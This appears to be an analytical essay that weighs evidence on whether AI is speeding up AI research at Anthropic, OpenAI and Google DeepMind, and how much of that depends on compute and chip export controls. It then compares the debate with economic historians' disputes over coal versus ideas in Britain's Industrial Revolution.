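METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. Tadepalli argues that this omission changes the answer because, if AI lets researchers produce ideas and code faster, the laboratory has good reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then come from the added chips.

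The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI multiplies the output of research labour by 1.74 and Anthropic expands research compute by the same factor, progress becomes 1.74 times as fast. A further factor of 1.15 from unknown causes would bring it to twice the original pace.

| Source of the speed-up | Growth in the input | Effect on the pace | Share |
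|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, multiplied by AI | 1.74-fold | 1.74^0.55 ≈ 1.36 | 44% |
| Research compute | 1.74-fold | 1.74^0.45 ≈ 1.28 | 36% |
| Unexplained | – | 1.15 | 20% |
| All together | – | 2.0 | 100% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that METR's 80 percent splits into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for chips. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the effects multiply.

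The formula could also yield METR's figure. If labour had grown 2.74-fold and research compute only 1.36-fold, the pace would again have doubled, with 80 percent of the gain from labour. On a logarithmic scale, Anthropic's research compute would then have grown less than a third as much as the formula recommends. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since frontier laboratories constantly think about how to divide their compute.

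Tadepalli also assumes that each extra chip costs the laboratory as much as the last. In practice, the laboratory has to buy new research chips or divert them from training and serving customers, and the cost probably rises as it takes more. AI's share would reach 80 percent if that cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are stronger complements than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold. One Anthropic researcher told METR that only "ideas & compute", and no longer code, held up the work, which is consistent with stronger complementarity.

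Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research compute grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, so Anthropic could afford more experiments. But the figure includes the chips that serve customers, and compute was already growing quickly in the earlier period. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than it did before.

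Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, one can reasonably credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra chips. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But someone who wants to know whether AI could have produced the same acceleration on a fixed stock of chips needs Tadepalli's way of counting. In the table's example, the pace would have risen by 36 percent instead of 74 percent if Anthropic had expanded labour but not research compute.

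### Cotra's reading

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same report, arguing that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If each used to provide half of it, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this speedup. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments did not speed up, labour must have grown by the square of the speedup, which is between fourfold and ninefold. Since faster research uses up the easy ideas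 sooner, labour also has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at about tenfold, stresses that this is very uncertain, and notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

Cotra's tenfold increase in labour means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in one. Employing ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for such claims. A company has a fourfold gain if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing all of it but having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay, which predates METR's assessment, describes even a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

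Cotra and Tadepalli can't both be fully right. If labour had grown tenfold and Anthropic had expanded research compute to match, the formula would put progress at ten times the old pace before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, far above anything METR measured. So either researchers' productivity rose by much less than tenfold, or there are too few chips to use most of the extra labour. In the second case, AI has become extremely good at research work but the supply of experiments limits the results, as the physical view predicts.

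Cotra reaches the more alarming conclusion that if faster research soon produces better AI researchers, and the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will keep compounding, which one year of faster growth can't establish.

### What OpenAI's agents do, and what they cost

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. That month, its research organisation ran AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered, as Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research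 day* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main success rates from a November follow-up. These are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
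| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% |

Agents improved a great deal in seven months, but a 46 percent success rate doesn't produce a similar gain in research. Even if a researcher's whole day consisted of such tasks and failed attempts took no time, the researcher would still have to do 54 percent of the work, so output would rise at most 1.85-fold. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably choose ones that suit the agents. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

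The agents are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At $1.50 an hour, the rental price that MIT FutureTech used for an H100 chip, $2,400 would keep about 67 chips running around the clock. The agents probably use fewer chips than that, since list prices include a profit margin. Still, the AI labour assisting each researcher takes a substantial number of chips that the laboratory could have used for experiments.

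### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and to organisational investment.

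A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark and the earlier statement could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research labour each year just to keep its pace, and AI may be supplying it. Progress would then look steady, but it would have slowed without AI. More frequent releases are also compatible with steady progress if each one brings a smaller improvement.

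The index is a better guide than the interview to whether progress accelerated, because it is a measurement rather than an opinion. But it is no better a guide to what AI contributed, since Google DeepMind can't observe how much progress it would have made without AI.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Naam's estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself dates from September, before these reports from METR and Google DeepMind. Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace, and that the data then available showed no acceleration. Naam also notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that the estimate could be wrong.

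A simple calculation shows how far this is from METR's result. In a loop that barely sustains itself, every 1 percent of improvement leads to another 1 percent. If the real loop is a fifth as strong, 1 percent leads to another 0.2 percent, then 0.04 percent, and so on, for a total of 1.25 percent. Feedback then makes progress 25 percent faster. If the loop is a tenth as strong, the gain is 11 percent. To double the pace permanently, the loop would need half the strength required to sustain itself, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

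If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and the new pace lasts, Naam's estimate is several times too low, though the loop could still be well short of a runaway. The conflict disappears if the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, or if it is temporary. A laboratory that gives all its researchers good coding agents in one year gets a burst of extra progress, but it has to find another such improvement to get another burst.

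The companies may also differ. Anthropic could have adopted agents earlier, or its later growth could look faster because it started from a slower period. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. Google DeepMind's figures, like Naam's, might look different with a few more months of data.

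The best way to separate these explanations would be for each company to publish its research compute, staff numbers and capability scores every month, using shared definitions. Answering Tadepalli's question would then take much less guesswork.

### Chip restrictions as a natural experiment

In every case so far, AI labour and chips grew together. One way to separate their effects would be to restrict chips for some laboratories and not others. The United States has done something like this since 2022 by restricting the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Economists call this a natural experiment because no researcher arranged it. Chinese laboratories still have skilled researchers and can read the same papers. The more AI progress depends on chips, the further these laboratories should fall behind.

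Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are slightly behind the best models that companies offer to the public while keeping the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the two groups using test scores. In early December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, trailed by about three months. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. American companies also use stronger models internally than they release, so open-weight models are further behind the true frontier.

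A three-month lag can be compared with earlier figures from Epoch AI, which imply that a laboratory with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would trail by about eight and a half months (0.39/0.55 of a year). If the leaders now move twice as fast, the same shortage of compute would put it only about four months behind. So a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability when the leaders accelerate, and a short lag doesn't prove that chips hardly matter.

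A short lag might also mean that Chinese laboratories use better methods for their chips, or that they have more chips than the restrictions suggest. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was about six months behind, twice Kimi's lag. Amazon can buy any chip on the market, so chips alone evidently don't determine how laboratories rank, though Amazon may have chosen to use its chips for other things.

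### Copying from the leaders

American and Chinese laboratories are harder to compare because they do not work independently. Epoch AI lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up. It can improve algorithms and data faster than rivals with more compute, reproduce their innovations, or use their models, for instance by training on the models' output text. Only the first could put it in the lead, while the other two mainly help it catch up.

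A developer that trains on a rival's output benefits from the rival's experiments without paying for them. Denain and Wu, who studied the stock-market filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, describe the final training run as only the last step of a long and expensive search. If a leader spent nine-tenths of its development compute on that search and the rest on the final run, a follower that could learn exactly what worked would need only a tenth as much compute.

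To the extent that Chinese laboratories copy, their short lag behind American ones reflects how long copying takes. The lag then offers little support for the claim that clever researchers can do without chips, because the necessary experiments still took place on American hardware. The claim would have much stronger support if a laboratory with far fewer chips took a clear lead and held it, because copying could not explain that lead.

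### Efficiency born of scarcity

Scarcity may also have changed how Chinese researchers work. A laboratory that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to get more out of the ones it owns, so some of its improvements might never have happened under free trade. This is an example of the workaround claim, and it suggests that the restrictions are less effective than the loss of chips alone would imply.

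The advantage lasts only while rivals lack the same methods. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips halves the compute a model needs, and so catches up with a competitor that has 20,000. Once it publishes the method, the competitor can use it too and is ahead by a factor of two again. More generally, Epoch AI argues that a new method closes the gap only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with plenty. Some methods might, such as ways of coping with slow connections between chips. A scale-dependent algorithm widens the gap, because it gives the most help to the laboratory with the larger training run.

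### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers also kept some access to the best hardware under the restrictions. They could not import Nvidia's leading chips freely, but they could rent time on them in data centres outside China. So until late 2026, the natural experiment compared laboratories that could buy chips freely with laboratories that had to rent some of their compute abroad.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new American rule took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, which is too short to see any effect on models. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)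 cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, it would have to lose almost four-fifths of its research compute to slow down that much, since 0.21^0.45 is about a half. If researchers can achieve nothing without experiments, losing half would be enough. Final training runs add to the delay, because the same run takes twice as long on half as many chips. So Moonshot's expectation implies that either it rents most of its compute abroad or its researchers can't do much to make up for missing chips.

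This is a forecast from anonymous sources, and Moonshot would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule. The next year or two should provide a better test, if the government enforces the rule and developers don't find another way to rent. That test should compare how fast Chinese models improve with how fast they improved before, because the gap between Chinese and American models also depends on how fast the American ones improve. Even a clear slowdown would leave some doubt about its cause if American companies make it harder to copy their models at the same time.

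## What economic historians found about coal and ideas

Economic historians face a similar problem with the Industrial Revolution, because inventions and energy use grew together. From about 1760, British manufacturers began to spin cotton by machine, smelt iron with coke (purified coal) and drive machinery with steam. Earlier spurts of economic growth had faded, but this one continued. Britain had both plentiful coal and unusually skilled mechanics, and historians disagree about which better explains why it industrialised first.

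### An economy that ran on plants

The historian E. A. Wrigley made the best-known case for energy. Before people burned much coal, they got nearly all their energy from recently grown plants. Wrigley explains in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that people and animals, fuelled by food and fodder, did most of the mechanical work. Wood supplied the heat, and wind and water added a little more energy. Campop (2024), a site by Cambridge population historians, traces all this energy back to sunlight. Wrigley called such an economy organic.

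An organic economy eventually runs short of land, because an acre that grows wood for a furnace can't also grow grain for people or hay for horses. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, quote Wrigley's estimate that making 10,000 tons of iron required felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Good engineering couldn't remove this limit. In a review of Wrigley's work, Jones (2016) describes England's old watermills, with their elaborate levers and gears, as the work of people whose skill had advanced further than their sources of energy.

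Coal holds energy that plants captured from sunlight hundreds of millions of years ago, so using it takes up hardly any farmland. Wrigley calculated that the coal England mined in 1800 gave as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution* cites an estimate that woods covering half of Britain and supplying only ironworks could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, half of the roughly 2.5 million tonnes Britain made in 1850.

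Wrigley considers coal necessary but not sufficient for the Industrial Revolution. He is more concerned with why growth continued than with how it began. According to *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011), he holds that the Dutch also had the necessary institutions, but that a limited supply of renewable energy held back their investment.

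The acreage figures prove that Britain could not have grown all this energy at home, but not that it needed so much. Without coal, manufacturers might have used less fuel, built more waterwheels, imported wood, or moved into trades that need little heat.

### Dear labour and cheap coal

Wrigley's argument explains how growth could continue, but not why anyone invented machines that burn coal. Robert Allen proposed a reason in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). As Stern and Kander summarise it, labour was more expensive and coal cheaper in Britain than in the Netherlands, Belgium and China, so replacing workers with coal-burning machines paid there even when the machines were very inefficient.

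Suppose a machine does the work of ten people and burns a ton of coal a day. If a day's wage in Britain is 1 shilling and a ton of coal costs 5, the machine saves 10 shillings in wages and burns 5 shillings' worth of coal. In another country, where wages are half as high and coal costs 20 shillings a ton, it saves 5 shillings in wages and burns 20 shillings' worth of coal, so nobody there has a reason to build it or spend years improving it. If British engineers then cut its coal use to a fifth, the coal costs only 4 shillings a day in the other country, and the machine saves money there too.

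Steam engines improved by more than that. Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that engines of the type Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712 burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. (Crafts writes "per year", evidently a slip.) James Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. Allen's theory can thus explain both why Britain adopted steam first and why other countries adopted it later.

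The economic historian Joel Mokyr replies that prices influence what inventors work on but do not make people inventive. If Britain had had no coal, he argues, its engineers would have used the same ingenuity to do without it. In a passage that Fernihough and O'Rourke quote, Mokyr calls scarcity "a steering mechanism, not a primum movens" (first mover) of technological progress.

### Useful knowledge and skilled hands

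Mokyr's own explanation is that people learned more and shared their knowledge more effectively. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do something, such as smelt iron, and calls both "useful knowledge". People can discover a technique by luck, but it is hard for them to improve it without knowing why it works.

The history of high-pressure steam supports both Mokyr and Allen. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines for Cornish tin mines early in the nineteenth century. According to Crafts, engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat finally explained why it saved fuel. But coal was very expensive in Cornwall, so mine owners there wanted efficient engines before anyone understood the theory.

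A design is also of little use without people who can build the machine and keep it running. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, tested this by examining which features of 41 English counties in the 1760s predicted how far they would industrialise by the 1830s, measured by the growth of the textile industry. Counties that began with low wages and strong mechanical skills industrialised most, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal predicted little.

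The finding about wages is awkward for Allen. If expensive labour was the reason to use machines, we would expect them to spread first where labour was most expensive. Allen can answer that he was comparing countries. British wages may have been high enough to make machines worth inventing, even if mill owners then looked for the cheapest workers within Britain. But the study of counties doesn't support the idea that high wages drew machines to a place.

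Early textile machines ran mostly on water power, and *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), an earlier version of the study, accepts that coal was unimportant for driving them. The finding about coal therefore doesn't apply to ironmaking or to the steam-powered mills of later decades.

Coal may also have contributed to the skills. British forges, glassworks, potteries and brick kilns burned it long before 1760. If cheap heat allowed a county to support more metalworkers, part of the apparent effect of skill was an indirect effect of coal. A comparison of counties with equally skilled workers would miss that part.

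### Cities near and far from coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke reasoned that if the new technologies made coal valuable, cities near coalfields should have grown faster than other cities after those technologies appeared, but not before. To test this, they collected the populations of 2,147 European cities at intervals between 1300 and 1900 and measured each city's distance to the nearest of 124 coalfields.

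Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any lasting advantage a city had, such as being a capital. Fernihough and O'Rourke also allowed for Europe-wide growth, for different trends in each state, and for soil, climate, rivers and coasts. These steps rule out many other reasons why cities near coal might have grown faster.

Two problems remained. Companies might have opened mines because a growing city was nearby, in which case the city's growth led to the mining rather than the other way round. Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of how easily a city could get coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore predicted each city's distance from a coalfield using its distance from rock of the Carboniferous period, which often contains coal and whose location cities could not influence. They then used the predicted distances in place of the measured ones.

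Before 1750, nearness to coal made no detectable difference to a city's population. Afterwards, each 1 percent increase in proximity, defined as one divided by distance, went with a population about 0.196 percent larger. A city 10 kilometres from a coalfield was therefore about 1.57 times as large as an otherwise similar city 100 kilometres away (10^0.196 ≈ 1.57). With the measured distances, the factor is only 1.23, which Fernihough and O'Rourke attribute to straight-line distance being a crude measure. Outside the United Kingdom, the effect was clear only by 1900.

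This is strong evidence that coal influenced where Europe's cities grew. Their best-known figure, that coal-using technology explains about 60 percent of urban growth between 1750 and 1900, is much less secure. They calculated how large each city would have been if the coal effect were zero. But they measured proximity to coal as the logarithm of 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, which is zero at 10,000 kilometres. The calculation therefore compares the real Europe with one in which every city is 10,000 kilometres from coal, about the distance from London to Tokyo.

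They multiplied by 10,000 only for convenience. Multiplying by 1,000 instead would leave the difference between near and far cities unchanged but lower coal's share of total growth, perhaps by half. When the method starts from 1850, it attributes an impossible 106 percent of the growth to coal. The abstract of the published version, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), reports that cities near coalfields grew faster but gives no share of total growth.

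A gap between cities can also widen without any extra growth overall. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 people, and 20,000 move from the one far from coal to the one near it. The nearer city is now 50 percent larger than the other, but their total population has not changed. Some of coal's measured effect may have been movement of this kind, and we can't tell how much from the comparison.

### How late steam arrived

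Some accounts of the Industrial Revolution begin with Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769. Crafts shows how slowly it spread.

| Year | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
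| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam contributed to growth in output per worker. He multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper power. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but steam engines' share of national income was only 0.4 percent. The product is about 0.016 percent a year, which Crafts rounded to 0.02. He assumed no savings from cheaper power in those years because the cost of steam power hardly changed.

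Steam's contribution, including railways, to growth in output per worker rose to 0.20 percent a year between 1830 and 1850 and to 0.38 percent between 1850 and 1870, then fell to 0.21 percent. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew about 0.4 percent a year between 1780 and 1831 and a little over 1 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore supplied roughly a twentieth of the growth in the early period and about a third at its peak. Crafts (2004) dates that peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

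But Crafts measured steam rather than coal, and coal could have been very important in 1800 even though steam was not. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines burned only about a tenth of England's coal that year. Most of the rest heated homes, furnaces and kilns.

Growth accounting may also undervalue the early engines. Newcomen's engines were inefficient, but they pumped water out of coal mines. Without them, flooding kept miners from working below about 50 metres, according to the Economics Observatory. Growth accounting counts what the pumps earned and the savings from cheaper power, but not everything people did with the coal that the pumps made accessible. Crafts also left out wider effects, such as changes in how factories organised work. He expects that including these effects would make steam's late peak more pronounced,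 because most of them came after 1850.

### Whether Britain could have managed without coal

Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, make the strongest case that coal mattered little. They begin with two possible reasons why coal output grew so much. One is that miners invented better methods just as the easy coal was running out. Without those inventions, coal would have become very expensive and growth might have stopped. The other is that plenty of coal was available at about the same cost all along, and people began to buy more of it.

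Clark and Jacks looked for the answer in the rents that mining companies paid landowners for each ton they dug. Suppose a landowner can earn 1 shilling a ton now but expects 2 shillings in five years, because the cheap seams will soon be exhausted. At the interest rate of the time, about 4.5 percent, 1 shilling would grow to only about 1.25 in five years, so the landowner should leave the coal in the ground. If many landowners do this, coal becomes scarce, and the rent on easily mined coal rises until some are willing to sell. Rents are therefore high today if landowners expect mining costs to rise steeply.

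In a simulation with sharply rising costs, rents in the 1740s were 42 percent of the price at Newcastle, but actual rents in the north-east averaged about 10 percent of the price at the pit. An alliance of coal owners paid £300 a year to keep one colliery near the Tyne shut from 1734 to 1776. The alliance would have had little need to pay if the landowner had expected to gain by waiting to mine the coal.

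Clark and Jacks conclude that coal was not about to run short. They estimate that mining became only about 10 percent more productive between the 1760s and the 1860s, and that without this improvement the economy of the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent smaller. But their figures start in 1740, when Newcomen's steam pumps had been in use for nearly thirty years, so they don't measure the value of the pump itself.

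They also estimated what Britain would have lost without its own coal. If the same coal had been in the Netherlands or Ireland, the extra shipping would have cost British users about 3.9 percent of national income. If Europe had had no coal, Britain could have imported firewood from the Baltic. Households spent about 2 percent of national income on coal, and firewood would have cost them about twice as much, a loss of about 2 percent. Industry would have lost at least another 4 percent if it had used as much energy as before. A total of 6 percent is about two and a half years of growth at the pace of the time. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite a lower figure from the published version, at most 4 percent.

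Mokyr used a similar calculation to argue that coal can't explain Ireland's failure to industrialise. Irish coal cost up to two and a half times as much as British coal, but outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4 percent of a manufacturer's costs. At those upper limits, the more expensive coal raised total costs by about 6 percent, and lower Irish wages should have more than made up for it. He also points out that the Dutch could import coal by sea and also had peat and wind.

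These calculations work well for a country buying a little more fuel, but are less reliable for replacing all of Britain's coal. According to Clark and Jacks, replacing household coal alone in the 1860s would have taken the yearly growth of 25 million acres of woodland, nearly as much land as all of England's farmland. Their figures imply that replacing industrial coal too would have taken about 72 million acres, more than the area of Great Britain. The Baltic and Canada had vast forests, but as Britain bought more wood, loggers would have had to go further from rivers and ports, which would have raised the price.

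Clark and Jacks accept that their estimates become less reliable as the imagined Britain becomes less like the real one. They expect ironmaking would mostly have moved abroad, with only a modest loss because the largest productivity gains came from textiles. That is plausible for 1800 but harder to believe for the railway age, when Britain needed millions of tonnes of iron and every other country would also have been making it with wood.

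An input may account for a small share of costs because it is cheap, even if people can't easily do without it. The historian Theo Balderston points out that between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned 10 pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Coal was still a small share of the industry's costs because it was so abundant.

### Why a cheap input can still be essential

Stern and Kander built a model in which energy can be essential and still account for a small share of costs. Output in the model depends on energy and on a combination of labour and capital. Using Swedish data for 1853 to 1998, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between energy and the labour-capital combination at 0.64 to 0.69, which is below 1 and so makes them complements.

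If σ is two-thirds and the two inputs have equal weight, the model becomes

Y = (½V^(−½) + ½E^(−½))^(−2)

Here Y is output and V is labour and capital together, including improvements in how well people use them. E is effective energy, which rises when people use more energy, better fuels or more efficient equipment. If V and E are both 1, Y is also 1. The table keeps V at 1 and varies the amount of energy.

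| Effective energy E | Output Y | Energy's share of costs | Effect of doubling energy | Effect of doubling labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 76% | +65% | +16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | +37% | +37% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9% | +6% | +86% |

When energy is scarce, more labour or better machines add little because they lack the energy they need. If E stays at 1 while labour and capital grow a hundredfold, output rises only 3.3-fold, and it cannot exceed 4 however much they grow. Wrigley's organic economy behaves much like this. When energy is abundant, extra energy adds little, and nearly all further growth comes from labour and capital. An economist who studied only the bottom row might reasonably leave energy out of a theory of growth.

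The bottom row also shows why a cost share can mislead. Energy is 9 percent of costs there, and losing half of it reduces output by about 7 percent, but losing 99 percent reduces output by 70 percent. The small loss that Clark and Jacks estimated is consistent with the model because they assumed Britain could buy a replacement for coal at about twice the price. The disagreement is about whether enough of that replacement existed.

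Sweden's history fits this pattern. The energy that Swedes used, including firewood, food for workers and fodder for animals, was worth about 90 percent of GDP in 1800 and about 10 percent in 2000. If σ were exactly 1, energy's share of costs would have stayed constant. But the share might instead have fallen because people moved from work that needs much energy, such as subsistence farming, to work that needs little. Stern and Kander find this explanation hard to rule out.

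They then used the model to estimate how Sweden would have developed if one source of growth had been missing. If energy use had stayed at its 1800 level, income per person in 2000 would have been 42 percent of its actual level. Without better ways of using energy, it would have been 24 percent, and without improvements in the use of labour, 28 percent. If the quantity and quality of energy and the efficiency of its use had all stayed at their 1800 levels, income per person would have fallen to a third of its level in 1800.

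These results support Wrigley's view that growth needed more effective energy. But a better stove or steam engine is an idea, and the model counts it as an increase in effective energy, so the results do not show that energy mattered more than ideas. In these simulations, losing such improvements did more damage than losing the growth in energy use. A later study, *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, found that energy and better ways of using it contributed more than a third of Sweden's growth between 1850 and 1950. Until about 1890, better use of traditional energy sources contributed more than better use of modern ones.

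The model has other weaknesses. It takes inventions as given, which suits Sweden better than Britain, because Sweden could adopt what others had invented. Data on capital begin only in 1850, so the simulation of earlier decades relies on assumptions. The estimates also imply that Swedes became worse at using labour and capital in the late nineteenth century, which is hard to believe. Stern and Kander suggest that the true σ may be somewhat lower than their estimate, which would mean that energy was even harder to replace.

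### Disagreements about causes and about the word "cause"

Wrigley and Mokyr both accept that better technology drove the Industrial Revolution and that coal alone would not have produced it, which is more agreement than their books' reputations suggest. England had mined coal since the Middle Ages without industrialising. Nobody in the debate denies that coal became important for making iron, and few now dispute that steam engines contributed little to growth before 1830.

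Some of the remaining disagreements are about what happened and why. Allen holds that high wages led British inventors to develop labour-saving machines, whereas Mokyr thinks they would have invented something useful at almost any wage. Historians could test this by comparing what inventors worked on in places with different wages and fuel prices. They could also help judge Clark and Jacks's estimates by studying how much the price of Baltic wood rose when British demand increased.

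Other disagreements arise because historians mean different things by a cause, so they can agree on the facts and still name different causes. Mokyr asks what changed in the eighteenth century, and he emphasizes ideas because the coal had been there all along. Wrigley emphasizes coal because he wants to explain why growth continued.

Crafts asks how much of the growth in a given period came from steam, while Clark and Jacks ask how much poorer Britain would have been without its coal. An input can contribute little to growth over a period and still be essential. For example, if a farm's water supply never changes, water contributes nothing to growth in the farm's output, but the farm would fail without it.

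The studies also cover different decades. Kelly and colleagues find that skill mattered and coal did not in a period that ends in the 1830s, before steam dominated British industry. Coal's effect on European cities was largest in 1900, and steam contributed most to British growth after 1850. Mechanical skill could therefore explain where the Industrial Revolution began, and coal could have allowed it to continue. Clark and Jacks would still dispute coal's role. No industrial economy the size of Britain's ran on wood and water, so the case for coal after 1850 depends on estimates of how well such an economy would have done.

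## How far the industrial analogy carries over to AI

Writers with opposite views of AI cite the Industrial Revolution, and their conclusions depend on which parts of it they compare to which parts of AI. If AI is like horsepower, it is one input among many, and even a huge supply achieves little until the other inputs increase too. If it is like Mokyr's useful knowledge, it helps people find new inputs and make better use of old ones. Other writers compare compute to coal. On that comparison, Wrigley's account suggests that AI progress will slow when chips and electricity run short, whereas Clark and Jacks's estimates suggest that laboratories could find a substitute at modest cost.

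### A "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Both worked at Epoch AI before helping to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu said the term "intelligence explosion" is like "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Mechanical power grew enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and he thinks those changes may have mattered as much.

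Crafts's figures for Britain fit this description. Between 1800 and 1870, steam and water power together grew about fifteenfold. The population grew to about two and a half times its size, so power per person rose roughly sixfold, while output per worker rose by only about 70 percent. Measuring the Industrial Revolution in horsepower would therefore greatly overstate how much richer it made people.

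Besiroglu and Erdil argue that a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main thing holding the world economy back. New technology also needs better supply chains, advances in other industries, and customers. Erdil gives the example of the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows is simple, but Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted. American homes in 1880 also had no electricity, so he had to build power stations and lines before people could use the bulb. Besiroglu adds that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel, because manufacturers learned how to improve panels by making them.

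Besiroglu and Erdil apply the same reasoning to AI research. Besiroglu pointed out that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction were both ways to make good use of more hardware, and that most such advances came from laboratories with plenty of chips. Patel countered with a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would progress at a third of their usual pace, so they thought ideas could make up for much of the loss. Greenblatt's formula gives a lower figure, about a fifth. Erdil replied that a researcher who loses chips can still learn from colleagues who kept theirs, so the survey can't show what would happen if the whole industry lost chips.

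Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize* (2025), calls it absurd to deny that poor reasoning is a huge bottleneck. He accepts that there are others but argues that people remove them by reasoning well, since someone has to work out how to upgrade a supply chain. He also thinks Erdil confuses complements with bottlenecks. Two inputs can make each other more valuable without either being a bottleneck.

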